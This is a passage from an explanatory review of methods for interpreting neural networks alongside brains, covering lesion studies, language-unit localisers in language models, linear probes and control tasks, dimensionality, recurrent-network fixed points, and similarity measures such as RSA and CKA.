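In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained one network to recognise both individual faces and object categories, without building in any division between the two tasks. To test whether the network had separated them anyway, they removed the units that mattered most for each task. Removing the face units impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing the object units did the reverse, which is a double dissociation.

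Other visual categories separated to varying degrees. Dobs and colleagues conjecture that the brain, too, has specialised regions because specialisation is a good solution to its tasks. Training on the tasks was enough to produce the division in the network, but the division in the brain could have come from an innate bias towards faces instead. Training on face labels doesn't seem to be necessary, since *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports selective deficits after lesions in networks trained without labels.

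### Language units in language models

Researchers who scan human brains often define a region using a functional localiser, which is a contrast between two conditions. To find the language network, they show people sentences and strings of nonwords, and pick the voxels that respond more strongly to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied this localiser to 18 large language models, which are networks trained to predict text. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords, and ranked its units by how much larger their activations were for the sentences. One of the models has 131,072 units by their count, so its top 1% is about 1,300 units.

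They then silenced these units in ten models. Given the words "The quick brown fox", the lesioned models produced gibberish, while models that had lost the same number of random units still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Even silencing the top 0.125% lowered scores on three collections of language tests, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The language units also responded more strongly to ordinary language than to arithmetic or computer code, as the human language network does.

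So the localiser finds units that the models depend on, but it is less clear that these units are specialised for language. A model that can only write gibberish will fail at almost any task, including arithmetic. To establish a dissociation, researchers would need a lesion that impairs language but leaves another ability intact, and the main lesion experiment measured only language tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) suggests that the localiser may have picked out outlier neurons, a small number of units with unusually large activations. Silencing them can disrupt a model on any task. Random units are a weak control because a random sample will contain few outliers. A better control would match the random units to the language units by activation size.

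AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localisers for two other human brain networks, one that responds to mentally demanding tasks and one involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs. Silencing the units these localisers picked out had a specific effect on hard mathematics problems in only three of the ten models, and on questions about false beliefs in only four. So a localiser that works in people may not find a counterpart in every model.

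Later work has used narrower contrasts. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 features of English syntax in seven models. The units they found supported the models' performance, and different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, relied on many of the same units. Because the sentences are so closely matched, the localiser is less likely to be detecting units that respond to any meaningful text.

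### A global workspace in language models?

Besides removing a unit, a researcher can test its influence by calculating how the output would respond to a small change in its activation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) used this idea to look for a counterpart of the brain's global workspace. According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain is automatic and inaccessible, but a small set of representations becomes available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use. Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

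Gurnee and colleagues use the Jacobian lens, named after the table of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. In *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, Bownds (2026) explains that the lens measures the average causal effect of an internal activation on the model's later output, across many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it has not yet done so. Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the J-space. They report that it lies in a band of intermediate layers and has all five properties they use to define a workspace.

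The J-space consists of representations chosen for their influence on the model's words, so we would expect the model to be able to report them. Evidence that it also uses them for reasoning is therefore more informative. A derivative describes the effect of a small change, and a nonlinear network may respond quite differently when the whole representation is removed. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the work by two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. It is not entirely independent, because they discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and their questions led to some of the later analyses. The claim that a model has a workspace in this sense is about which information it can use, and leaves open whether it has any experience.

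### When other units compensate

A unit can contribute to a network's output even if removing it has no visible effect. Suppose two units respond to beds, and the next layer recognises a bedroom if either is active. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both stops the network from recognising bedrooms. A researcher who tests units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Some training methods encourage such copies. Dropout, for example, silences a random fraction of the units at each training step, so storing the same information in several places can make a network more robust. Morcos and colleagues argued that a network would make only as many copies as it needed to withstand the dropout used in training. They tested this on digit-classification networks trained with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. Those trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they had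 to memorise, lost little accuracy until the lesions exceeded the fraction used in training. Beyond that point they were much more fragile than networks trained on the correct labels, a difference that a small lesion would not have revealed.

Gains on other classes can also hide the damage from removing a unit. If a network without its bed channel stops mistaking living rooms for bedrooms, its accuracy on living rooms rises while its accuracy on bedrooms falls. *Selectivity considered harmful* notes that such gains can often leave overall accuracy unchanged, so researchers should report the results for each class.

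Lesions in animals are also harder to interpret because the brain changes after an injury, and other regions may take over some of the lost function. A network with frozen weights can't reorganize in this way. During training, however, functions can move between layers. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's fifth layer, single channels in that layer mattered less to individual classes, and channels in the fourth layer mattered more.

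### The microprocessor test

Lesion results can mislead even when the lesion is perfectly controlled. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip has 3,510 transistors and was used in early home computers. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

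"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that removed each transistor from a simulated chip in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 had no effect. The remaining 385 were necessary for only one or two of the games. These transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that one game needed while it was starting and another did not, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only Donkey Kong needed it.

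Other methods did little better:

- Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen, although none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting it.
- Average activity in different parts of the chip showed rhythms resembling those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections and missed others, including the obvious effect of the accumulator (which holds the results of calculations) on the other registers.

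None of this led to the explanation an engineering student would give, that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers accordingly. Like Barrett and colleagues, Jonas and Kording conclude that more data will not be enough to understand the brain.

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is very different from a processor, and that their choice of behaviours was part of the problem, because starting a game uses many functions at once. They suggest that the lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. This is a serious qualification, since physiologists try hard to design tasks that isolate one function. However, Jonas and Kording add that it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that uses only one aspect of the brain.

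Jonas and Kording recommend processors as a test bed for new methods. Lindsay and Bau (2023), in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, argue that artificial neural networks can also serve as a test. Networks are in some ways the better choice because, like brains, they learn their tasks and spread the work over many units. Removing a single transistor from the processor stopped every game in 44% of cases. When Zhou and colleagues removed single channels from an AlexNet trained on scenes, its overall accuracy never fell by as much as one point. A method could fail on the processor because the processor is so fragile, and still work on a brain.

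The chip's designers know how it works, so researchers can check an analysis of it against the design. No one has such a blueprint for AlexNet, but researchers can still use one method to test another, as Morcos and Zhou did when they checked whether tuning predicted the effects of lesions.

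## Decoding, dimensionality and dynamics of whole layers

Some information exists only in combinations of units. For example, location relative to the head may exist only in this form in area 7a. To look for such information, researchers analyse whole rows of the stimulus-by-unit table instead of single columns.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations without changing the network itself. To test whether a layer carries information about faces, they take these steps:

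1. Show the network images that people have labelled as containing a face or not, and record the layer's activations $h$ for each image.
2. Set some of the images aside for testing.
3. On the remaining images, fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for faces and negative for everything else.
4. Measure how often the sign is right on the images set aside.

In the table of invented activations from the first section, a probe with weights of 1 and −1 and no offset gives 0.8 for the face and −0.5 for both the house and the car. It detects the face but can't distinguish the house from the car. Weights of 1 and 1 give 0.9 for the house and 0.7 for the car, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them, but a little noise could make the probe misclassify them.

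Decoding accuracy has to be measured on images set aside from training, because with 1,000 units and 500 training images, some choice of weights will fit almost any labels, including random ones.

### Untangling

A more powerful classifier would often decode more than a linear one, but *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) explains the choice of a linear classifier in terms of what the visual system has to achieve. Each glimpse of a face produces a pattern of activity across about a million output cells of the retina, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per cell. As the face turns, moves or changes size, the point travels over a curved surface called the object's manifold. In the retina, the manifolds of two faces are like two sheets of paper crumpled together. They don't intersect, so the activity contains the information that distinguishes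 the faces, but no flat plane separates them. DiCarlo and Cox showed this with computer models of two faces in images of 120 by 120 pixels. Mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting were enough to tangle the manifolds.

In their account, the ventral stream re-represents the image in stages until a plane can separate the objects. A weighted sum and a threshold are then enough to recognise an object, and a single neuron could plausibly compute both. They cite experiments in which linear classifiers accurately decoded an object's category from the firing rates of IT neurons within 300 milliseconds of the image appearing.

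Untangling doesn't add information. Suppose that a quantity $x$ lies between −1 and 1 for every view of a cup, but is below −2 for some views of a bowl and above 2 for the rest. No single threshold on $x$ separates cups from bowls. If the next layer has one unit that computes $\max(0,x)$ and another that computes $\max(0,-x)$, their sum is the absolute value of $x$, and a threshold of 1.5 on that sum separates the two. Both units are computed from $x$ alone, so they contain no information that $x$ didn't. This is why a linear probe can do better on a late layer than on the pixels, even though the pixels contain all the information the network receives about the image.

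The trend appears in rats as well as primates. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* reports that objects became more linearly separable from V1 to a later visual area. The researchers first tested this in single neurons by checking whether a linear decoder could tell two objects apart across 23 views of each.

### Did the probe do the work?

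If a layer preserves its input completely, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, and high accuracy then reflects the probe more than the layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this problem and tried it on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set, which the word kept wherever it appeared. For example, "run" might always count as an adverb. These labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The gap between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task shows how much of its success can't be explained by memorisation.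 Hewitt and Liang call this gap selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task, but it could memorise nearly all of the control task. Even the linear probe memorised much of it. The control task also complicated the comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between real and control accuracy was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorise.

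Their argument assumes that the layer can't contain the random labels, so any success on the control task must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after a new type of probe reached 74% on a control task, even though other tests had suggested that the probe itself contributed little to its results. The control task is an imperfect measure of the probe's own contribution, because each random label depends only on the word, and the layer encodes the word's identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the length of the shortest code for the labels given the activations, which reflects both how accurately a probe predicts the labels and how hard they are to extract.

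A control task also has to match the shortcut that a probe might use. For images, a close equivalent would be to give each individual object a random label that all photographs of it share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines states from successive points in a language model's written reasoning. States from earlier points succeeded more often when researchers inserted them elsewhere, so a probe could predict success just by detecting which point a state came from. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same point. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

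### Decodable information and used information

A probe that passes these checks shows that a layer contains information in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. For example, in a network trained to name animals, a probe may be able to decode from one layer whether a photograph was taken outdoors, because grass and sky affect many of that layer's units. The later layers might not use that information.

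To find out, researchers have to intervene, as in a lesion study. A common method removes the direction that the probe found,

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

and then checks whether the network's output changes. If it does, the removed direction affects the output. A null result is harder to interpret, for the same reason as when two units both respond to beds: the layer may carry the information along other directions too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction is not a test of whether the network needs the information. Training a new probe on $h'$ shows whether any of it is left. The same work illustrates how little a control task says about use. Its probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were almost perfect, and control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%, yet the question of what the networks relied on still needed separate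 experiments.

### Effective dimensionality

Unlike probes, which test for a chosen property, some measures describe the overall shape of a representation without labels. The simplest is its number of dimensions. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000 axes, but if its units rise and fall together, the activity may vary along only a few directions.

To count them, researchers compute the covariance matrix of the units' activations across many images. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity along one of these directions. The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

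$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the sum is 6 and its square is 36. The sum of the squares is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so $D = 36/18 = 2$. The activity varies along three directions, but $D$ is less than 3 because the variance is spread unevenly among them. If the same total variance were spread equally, with eigenvalues 2, 2 and 2, $D$ would be 36/12 = 3, and if it all lay along one direction, $D$ would be 1.

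The participation ratio gives little weight to directions with small variance, even when there are many of them. One eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1 give a $D$ of only about 1.2, although the low-variance directions might distinguish a wolf from a dog. The number of images also limits $D$, because $n$ images can vary along at most $n-1$ directions. A low value may therefore be due to a small image set rather than the layer.

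### Manifold capacity

You can't tell from dimensionality alone whether a layer is good for recognising anything. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) connected the shape of object manifolds to a measure of how well a linear readout can separate them, in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. If each category's whole manifold is assigned at random to one of two groups, a plane can almost always separate the groups when there are few categories and almost never when there are many. The manifold capacity is the number of categories per unit at which this change occurs.

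If every image of a category produced the same pattern, each manifold would be a single point and the capacity would be 2, the maximum. At the other extreme, if a category were $M$ unrelated images, the capacity would be $2/M$. A layer of 1,000 units could handle up to 2,000 categories in the ideal case, but only 40 if each category consisted of 50 unrelated images.

Cohen and colleagues measured capacity in AlexNet and in VGG-16, a deeper network of similar design, using photographs from ImageNet. At the pixel level, capacity was about the same as when they shuffled images between categories, so the pixels had almost no usable category structure. In the last layers, capacity was roughly ten times the shuffled value, and most of the rise came late in both networks. In untrained networks of the same design, capacity barely rose above the pixel level.

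Changes in the geometry explain much of the rise. In AlexNet, the effective dimension of a category's manifold fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last, and its radius, measured relative to the distances between categories, fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. This dimension counts only the variation that affects where the separating plane can go, so it differs from the participation ratio. The fall in dimension contributed more than the fall in radius. In the larger sets of images, though, dimension rose in the intermediate layers before it fell, and the participation ratio rose there too.

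Capacity is an average over random groupings, so it is a limited guide to performance on any particular task. If all the dog breeds lie close together, capacity falls, because many random groupings put some breeds on each side. But the same arrangement may make it easier to separate dogs from vehicles. Researchers have since trained networks to maximise capacity directly.

### Fixed points in recurrent networks

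All of these measures treat a representation as a static set of points. In a recurrent network, units also receive input from one another, so the activity keeps changing after the stimulus has gone. A common version obeys

$$\dot x_i = -x_i + \sum_k J_{ik}\tanh(x_k) + \sum_k B_{ik}u_k$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $\dot x_i$ its rate of change, $J$ the connections between units, and $B$ the connections from the inputs $u$. For short, $\dot x = F(x)$. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed to understand such networks through their fixed points, the states at which $F(x) = 0$ and the activity stays where it is.

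A memory for one bit needs only one variable. If $\dot x = x - x^3$, the fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. The slope of the right-hand side is $1 - 3x^2$, which is −2 at −1 and 1, so small disturbances there die away and the system can hold either value indefinitely. At 0 the slope is +1 and disturbances grow. This makes 0 the boundary between the two memories, and an input that pushes $x$ from −1 to just above 0 flips the bit.

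In a network of 1,000 units, nobody can solve $F(x) = 0$ by hand. Running the network until it settles finds only the stable points. Sussillo and Barak instead minimise

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2$$

which is half the squared speed of the activity and equals zero only at a fixed point. They start the search from many states that the network visits while doing its task. Around each point they find, they replace $F$ with its linear approximation, whose eigenvalues show along which directions the activity returns to the point and along which it moves away. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others.

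They applied the method to a network of 1,000 units that had learned to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits, and formed the corners of a cube. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) reports the same arrangement in smaller networks, but also shows that those networks can be altered to do the task without fixed points.

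Sixteen of the other fixed points were saddles with a single unstable direction, which led towards a memory state on either side. To test whether the network used them, Sussillo and Barak gave it pulses of increasing strength. Stronger pulses brought the activity closer to a saddle, until it crossed over and settled at the neighbouring corner. A cube has only 12 edges, so some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. The last two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

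The search also finds slow points, where $q$ is small but not zero. Another network had to report the average of the last two input pulses, which required remembering two continuous values. It stored them on a two-dimensional surface of slow points, where the activity drifted too slowly to matter during a trial. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on more complex ones.

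### Choosing what to attend to

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) applied population analysis to both a brain area and a trained network. Two macaques watched moving coloured dots and reported either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue, with an eye movement. Many researchers expected the brain to filter out the irrelevant feature before it reached the prefrontal cortex, where the decision forms.

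Mante and colleagues analysed 388 single-unit and 1,014 multi-unit recordings from in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. Single neurons responded to mixtures of motion, colour, context and the upcoming choice. The team therefore used regression to find one direction in the population's activity for each variable, and tracked the activity along these directions over time. They had recorded most of the neurons in separate sessions, so the population patterns combine data from many days.

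Irrelevant motion still reached the prefrontal cortex. Strong irrelevant motion moved the activity further along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength did, yet it hardly affected the monkey's choice. Early filtering can't easily explain that. The motion axis also overlapped little with the choice axis in either context, so some mechanism had to turn motion signals into movement along the choice axis in one context but not in the other.

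To find a candidate mechanism, the researchers trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network reproduced the main features of the recordings, and because they had its equations, they could study its fixed points. In each context, the network had an approximate line attractor, a row of nearly stable states along which the activity moved as evidence for a choice built up. A second direction, the selection vector, changed with context and determined how far an input moved the activity along this line.

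In a simplified example with three coordinates (choice, motion, colour), a pulse of motion is $u = (0,1,0)$ and moves the activity along the line by $s \cdot u$, where $s$ is the selection vector. If $s$ is $(1,1,0)$ in the motion context and $(1,0,1)$ in the colour context, the same pulse moves the activity by 1 in the motion context and by 0 in the colour context. The pulse has no component along the choice axis, so any movement along the line comes from the recurrent connections as the activity relaxes back to it.

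The network matched the cortex well but not completely. In one monkey, the colour signal was too ambiguous to rule out early filtering. Later, in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found that the activity first accumulates evidence roughly linearly and then rotates, which a single fixed choice axis can't fully describe. The network's design also excluded one possible explanation, because the context cue could not change the strength of the sensory inputs.

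Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models directly to the monkeys' prefrontal responses and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. Context changed the recurrent dynamics in one, as in the trained network, and subtly changed the inputs in the other. The second model specifies how strongly attention would have to alter the signals from sensory areas, so recordings from those areas could help to decide between the two.

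## Comparing two representations by their geometry

Mante and colleagues judged their network by whether its activity reproduced the main features of the recordings. But to rank dozens of networks against a brain area, researchers need a number for how similar two representations are. They can't get it by comparing units with neurons one by one, because they don't know which unit corresponds to which neuron. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that hidden units have no natural correspondence even between two artificial networks. A brain recording also covers only a few hundred neurons out of many millions, so the counterpart of a given unit, if it exists, probably wasn't recorded.

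### Distances instead of units

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids the problem by comparing images with images inside each system:

1. Show both systems the same images.
2. In each system, compute the distance between the response patterns for every pair of images.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

A set of 100 images gives 4,950 pairwise distances in each system, however many units or neurons the system has. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that the table of distances shows which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down. Researchers often call this pattern of distances the geometry of the representation.

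The method works across species and recording techniques. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early study in which Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed people and monkeys images of animate and inanimate objects. They computed one distance table from fMRI of human inferior temporal cortex and another from single neurons in the same region in monkeys, which let them compare the two directly.

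Suppose system A has two units and responds to three images with (0,0), (3,0) and (0,4). The distances between these responses are 3, 4 and 5. If system B has the same responses rotated by 90 degrees and doubled, its distances are 6, 8 and 10, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. Multiplying only A's second unit by 10 changes A's distances to 3, 40 and 40.1, and their correlation with the original distances falls to about 0.87.

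Whether the score should fall depends on what the researcher wants to know. Dividing the second unit's response by 10 recovers A exactly, so the stretched system contains the same information as A, and a linear mapping between them is perfect. But if every unit has the same amount of noise, stretching makes the third image much easier to tell from the other two and leaves the first two as hard to tell apart as before.

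Copying a unit has the same effect as stretching it. A system with 100 identical copies of A's second unit also has distances of 3, 40 and 40.1. A brain area's geometry therefore depends on how many neurons have each kind of tuning as well as on which kinds are present, and one kind may be far more common than another.

### CKA, canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the usual choice for comparing two artificial networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables of responses, with one row per image, after subtracting each unit's mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define linear CKA as

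$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit in one system and every unit in the other. It is also what you get by computing the dot products between all pairs of images in each system, multiplying the two resulting tables entry by entry, and adding up. CKA is therefore close to RSA, with dot products in place of distances. It is 1 for A and its rotated, doubled copy, and 0.90 for A and the stretched version.

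Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in $X$ and a weighted sum of the units in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across images. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations to get a score. Because the weights can undo any stretching, A and its stretched version get a score of 1.

With only three images, though, that score means nothing, because any two systems with two units each get a CCA score of 1 unless the three responses in either system lie on a line. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as there are images. Layers in convolutional networks often have more units than there are images. Two variants of CCA reduce its sensitivity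 to small, noisy directions. SVCCA discards them beforehand, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activity.

Kornblith and colleagues also had an empirical reason to keep the scale of each direction. Networks trained from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions, so the scale is partly a reproducible result of training. In their tests, CKA matched the corresponding layers of such networks, which the earlier measures did not do reliably.

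Procrustes distance also keeps the scale. It finds the rotation or reflection that brings one cloud of points as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining mismatch. If each table is first centred and scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1, the squared distance between A and its stretched version is 0.23.

| Measure | Ignores shifts, rotations and overall scale | Ignores stretching of one unit | A compared with stretched A |
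|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Yes | No | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | No | 0.90 |
| Procrustes distance (squared) | Yes, after scaling | No | 0.23 (identical = 0) |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The entries for RSA apply when it uses Euclidean distances and an ordinary correlation. Many researchers instead use one minus the correlation between two response patterns as the distance, and shifts and rotations can then change the score. Others correlate only the ranks of the distances, which would give A and its stretched version a score of 1 because the order of the three distances is the same.

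### Too few images, noise and outliers

Two systems can have a high CKA without having anything in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses a bias that arises when units far outnumber images. For two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with $n$ images and $p$ units, the expected score is roughly $p/(n+p)$, or 0.9 with 1,000 images and 9,000 units. With so many random columns, all images in each table are about equally dissimilar to one another, which makes the two tables look alike. The bias comes from each image's dot product with itself, so corrected versions of CKA leave those terms out.

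Noise in only one system has the opposite effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds strong, irrelevant noise across many units to one of two otherwise identical representations. CKA then falls to on the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ or below, where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the clean representation and $P$ is the number of data points. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 images, this is about 0.1. Comparisons between a network and a brain often have this problem, since only the brain recordings are noisy.

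Even between networks, where noise is not a problem, similarity scores stabilise only with many images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models became stable at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises small distances needed 30,000. Few neural datasets include repeated presentations of that many images.

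Researchers usually estimate the fMRI response to each stimulus by regression before they compare the responses. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) shows that this step introduces spurious patterns into the similarity table.

A single unusual image can also dominate the result. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a representation, made a copy, and moved some of the points in the copy a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

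$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of points that stayed in place, $\bar x_S$ is their mean, $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the points, and $D$ is the participation ratio. Moving one image away from the rest is equivalent to moving all the others away from it, so $\rho$ is then $1/n$. With 10,000 images, a $D$ of 25 and an image of typical length, the limit is about 0.0005. The other 9,999 images have exactly the same geometry in both systems.

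By the same formula, CKA can drop even when the network's behaviour does not change. If a plane separates two classes, moving the points of one class far away parallel to the plane lowers CKA, but the same classifier still works with the same margin. Davari and colleagues also modified trained networks to make CKA high or low without much change in what the networks did. Outliers also occur naturally. In work that Davari's group cites, Nguyen and colleagues found that a few dominant images produced the high similarity between the later layers of very large networks. Researchers can check for this by recomputing the score without the most extreme images.

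### High scores from different features

Two systems can have similar distance tables even when they respond to different properties of the images. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, demonstrated this with two simple systems whose equations they knew. Each object had two features and was represented as a point in a plane. In one system, the similarity of two objects depended on the distance between their points, and in the other it depended only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin.

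If birds lie to the right of the origin and bicycles above it, they are far apart in both distance and angle, so the two systems produce similar tables. But if dogs and aeroplanes lie in nearly the same direction at different distances from the origin, only the first system separates them. Dujmović and colleagues found a strong correlation between the same two systems with one set of objects and a weak one with another. They call the misleading agreement a mimic effect and the dependence on the choice of stimuli a modulation effect.

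They then found the same problems with recordings from monkey and human visual cortex, and argue that ordinary image sets make them likely. Such sets usually have a hierarchy of categories, such as faces and bodies within animate objects. Any system that separates the categories will show some of this hierarchy in its distances, whichever visual features it uses. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* uses this point to explain why networks with high RSA scores still fail to account for most psychology experiments on vision.

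A researcher who knows the confound can remove it, for instance by regressing the similarity of the images' pixels out of both tables. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because nobody has a full list of the confounds in photographs. Their objection applies to inferences about mechanism. A high RSA score is still good evidence that two systems have similar geometry for the images shown, and a low score can rule out a model that predicts a particular geometry.

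### Axes and superposition

RSA with Euclidean distances gives a score of 1 when comparing a layer with a randomly rotated copy of itself. Yet in Bau and colleagues' experiment, many concepts no longer had units that detected them after such a rotation. Measures unaffected by rotation therefore miss similarities and differences in the tuning of single units.

Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, tested whether this matters for comparisons with the brain. They used fMRI responses to natural images from the ventral stream, the dorsal stream and a lateral stream that processes motion and social information. They approximated each image-by-voxel table of responses as a combination of 20 components with no negative entries. Rotating the axes would generally create negative entries, so the components depend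 on the original axes. For each pair of images, they recorded whether the same component responded most strongly to both and averaged the result over 50 runs. They then correlated the resulting table with the same kind of table for a network.

For a trained AlexNet, RSA gave scores of 0.35 for the ventral stream, 0.22 for the lateral and 0.20 for the dorsal, while a regression score was no higher for the ventral stream than for the others. The new measure, which depends on axes, gave 0.19, 0.05 and 0.06, and the last two were close to the level of an untrained network. Absolute scores aren't comparable between methods, but the ventral stream stands out much more with the new measure, which is consistent with AlexNet's training on object recognition. The comparison is limited because the data come from voxels, not single neurons, and because still photographs are a poor test of areas that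 process motion.

Sensitivity to the units' axes doesn't solve the problem of superposition. In the earlier example with two units and three features, faces and houses each had their own unit, and cars activated both units at a strength of 0.7. Suppose that a second network gives faces and cars their own units and lets houses activate both. The two networks represent the same three features. Liu and colleagues show that, with many images and independent, equally variable features, RSA and linear CKA both approach

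$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}, \qquad G = A^\top A$$

where $A$ is the matrix that turns features into activations and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For these two networks the result is 0.80, although they have every feature in common.

The effect is much larger under heavy compression. If two networks each pack the same $n$ features into $m$ units at random, their expected score is about $m/(m+n)$, or 0.09 for 1,000 features and 100 units. In simulations, two systems that shared only some of their features could score higher than two that shared all of them but were more compressed. So ranking networks by CKA may not give the same order as ranking them by how many features they share.

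Liu and colleagues suggest comparing the features that sparse autoencoders recover. In simulations with known features, this brought the score close to 1 when they trained the autoencoders on the features themselves, though the score was somewhat lower when they used only the activations. They also compared DINO, a vision model trained without labels, with CLIP. For most pairs of layers, one model's sparse features predicted the other model's activations better than its own raw activations did. However, they trained each model's sparse code to reconstruct both models' activations, which could explain part of the gain.

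Random packing is also a worst case, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Networks with similar designs may pack their features in similar ways, and then the score falls less. Liu and colleagues haven't tested the method on brain recordings.

### Strong features and important features

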